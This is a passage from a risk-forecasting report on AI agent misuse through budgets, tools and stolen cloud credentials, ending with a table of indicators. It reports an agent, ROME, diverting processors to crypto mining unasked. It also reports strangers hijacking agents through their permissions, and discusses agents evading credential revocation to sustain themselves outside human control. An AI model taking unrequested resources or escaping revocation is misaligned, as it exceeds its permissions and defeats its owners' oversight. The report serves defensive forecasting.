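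A budget on its own doesn't support much autonomous misuse. An agent with $200 of prepaid credit can lose at most $200, and it stops when the money is gone. The risk grows when the agent can raise its own limit or the payment account refills automatically. A reliable spending cap outside the agent's control therefore reduces the risk from budgets more than the risk from tools or credentials, where a single inexpensive action can cause serious harm.

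Budgets also have little to do with whether agents will take resources without being asked. ROME diverted processors to cryptocurrency mining when it had no budget to spend and no task that called for mining. Giving an agent more money might remove one reason to look for resources elsewhere, but a lack of money doesn't explain ROME's behavior, and more money wouldn't have prevented it.

### Tools

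An agent's tool access determines who else can get hurt. There is strong evidence that criminals connect models to attack tools, but those tools are usually their own.

There are fewer real cases of strangers using an owner's tools. The intruder on Sekoia's decoy tried to use the platform's own agent, and Bankr's software turned Grok's replies into payments. Together with the high success rates in laboratory tests, these cases justify a moderately confident forecast that such attacks will become more common as companies give public-facing agents the power to pay, send or publish. Requiring approval for each consequential action would reduce the risk, but it would also remove some of the convenience that led the company to use an agent.

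### Cloud credentials

The evidence is strongest for misuse of cloud credentials. Intruders have used them at real companies to switch on models, create more keys, rent processors and run agents. TechRadar reports that one group, UNC6993, quickly ran up more than $100,000 in charges. Someone with a broad credential may also be able to get around separate limits on budgets and tools by changing them.

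An agent that holds such a credential is therefore a much more serious risk than one with a model key and a small budget. The record supports this whether a thief takes the credential, a stranger directs the agent, or the agent itself overreaches, though the evidence is far stronger for theft than for the other two.

Cloud credentials also come closest to what a self-sustaining agent would need, since the account's owner has already passed the identity checks and arranged payment. But the owner can revoke the credential, and the cloud company can suspend the account. Nothing in the published cases suggests that an agent has kept control of a victim's cloud account for long despite efforts by both to remove it.

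### Indicators to watch

Counts of scans and exposed servers will probably keep rising and won't settle much. The following developments would be more informative.

| Forecast | Would make it more likely | Would make it less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals put LLMjacking ahead of cryptojacking | One response team counts more LLMjacking than mining cases, using the same definitions each year | Mining cases keep growing while enforced caps reduce large AI bills |
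| Stolen access leads to many cheap autonomous attacks | Investigators trace successful break-ins to agents running on hijacked models | Most attack agents turn out to run on paid accounts or the attackers' own machines |
| Hijacked model servers work like a botnet | One operator coordinates attacks on real targets through many servers | Servers require logins by default and the number of long-lasting open ones falls |
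| Strangers hijack agents through the agents' permissions | Companies confirm cases involving internal agents, or find them in random audits | Similar audits find very few, and agents routinely check who is asking |
| Agents sustain themselves outside human control | An agent replaces lost access repeatedly, without help, on systems nobody prepared for it | Stronger models fail at this in realistic tests where defenders revoke access |

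Resale prices could offer an early hint of whether agents are making stolen access more valuable. If they are, criminals should be willing to pay more for it, and shops like Jet Night should find it harder to offer unlimited use for $60 a month. A falling price could mean either weak demand or a large supply of stolen keys. Anyone using prices this way would also need to know how much access customers were actually getting.

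METR tentatively planned to repeat its assessment in late 2026. A finding that internal rogue deployments had become hard to remove would be a substantial change from its view in March. Amodei's prediction that a large AI botnet was possible covers the period to September 2027. If none appears by then, the prediction won't have been disproved, since an attack can be feasible without anyone attempting it. A failed attempt by a capable group would be better evidence against it.
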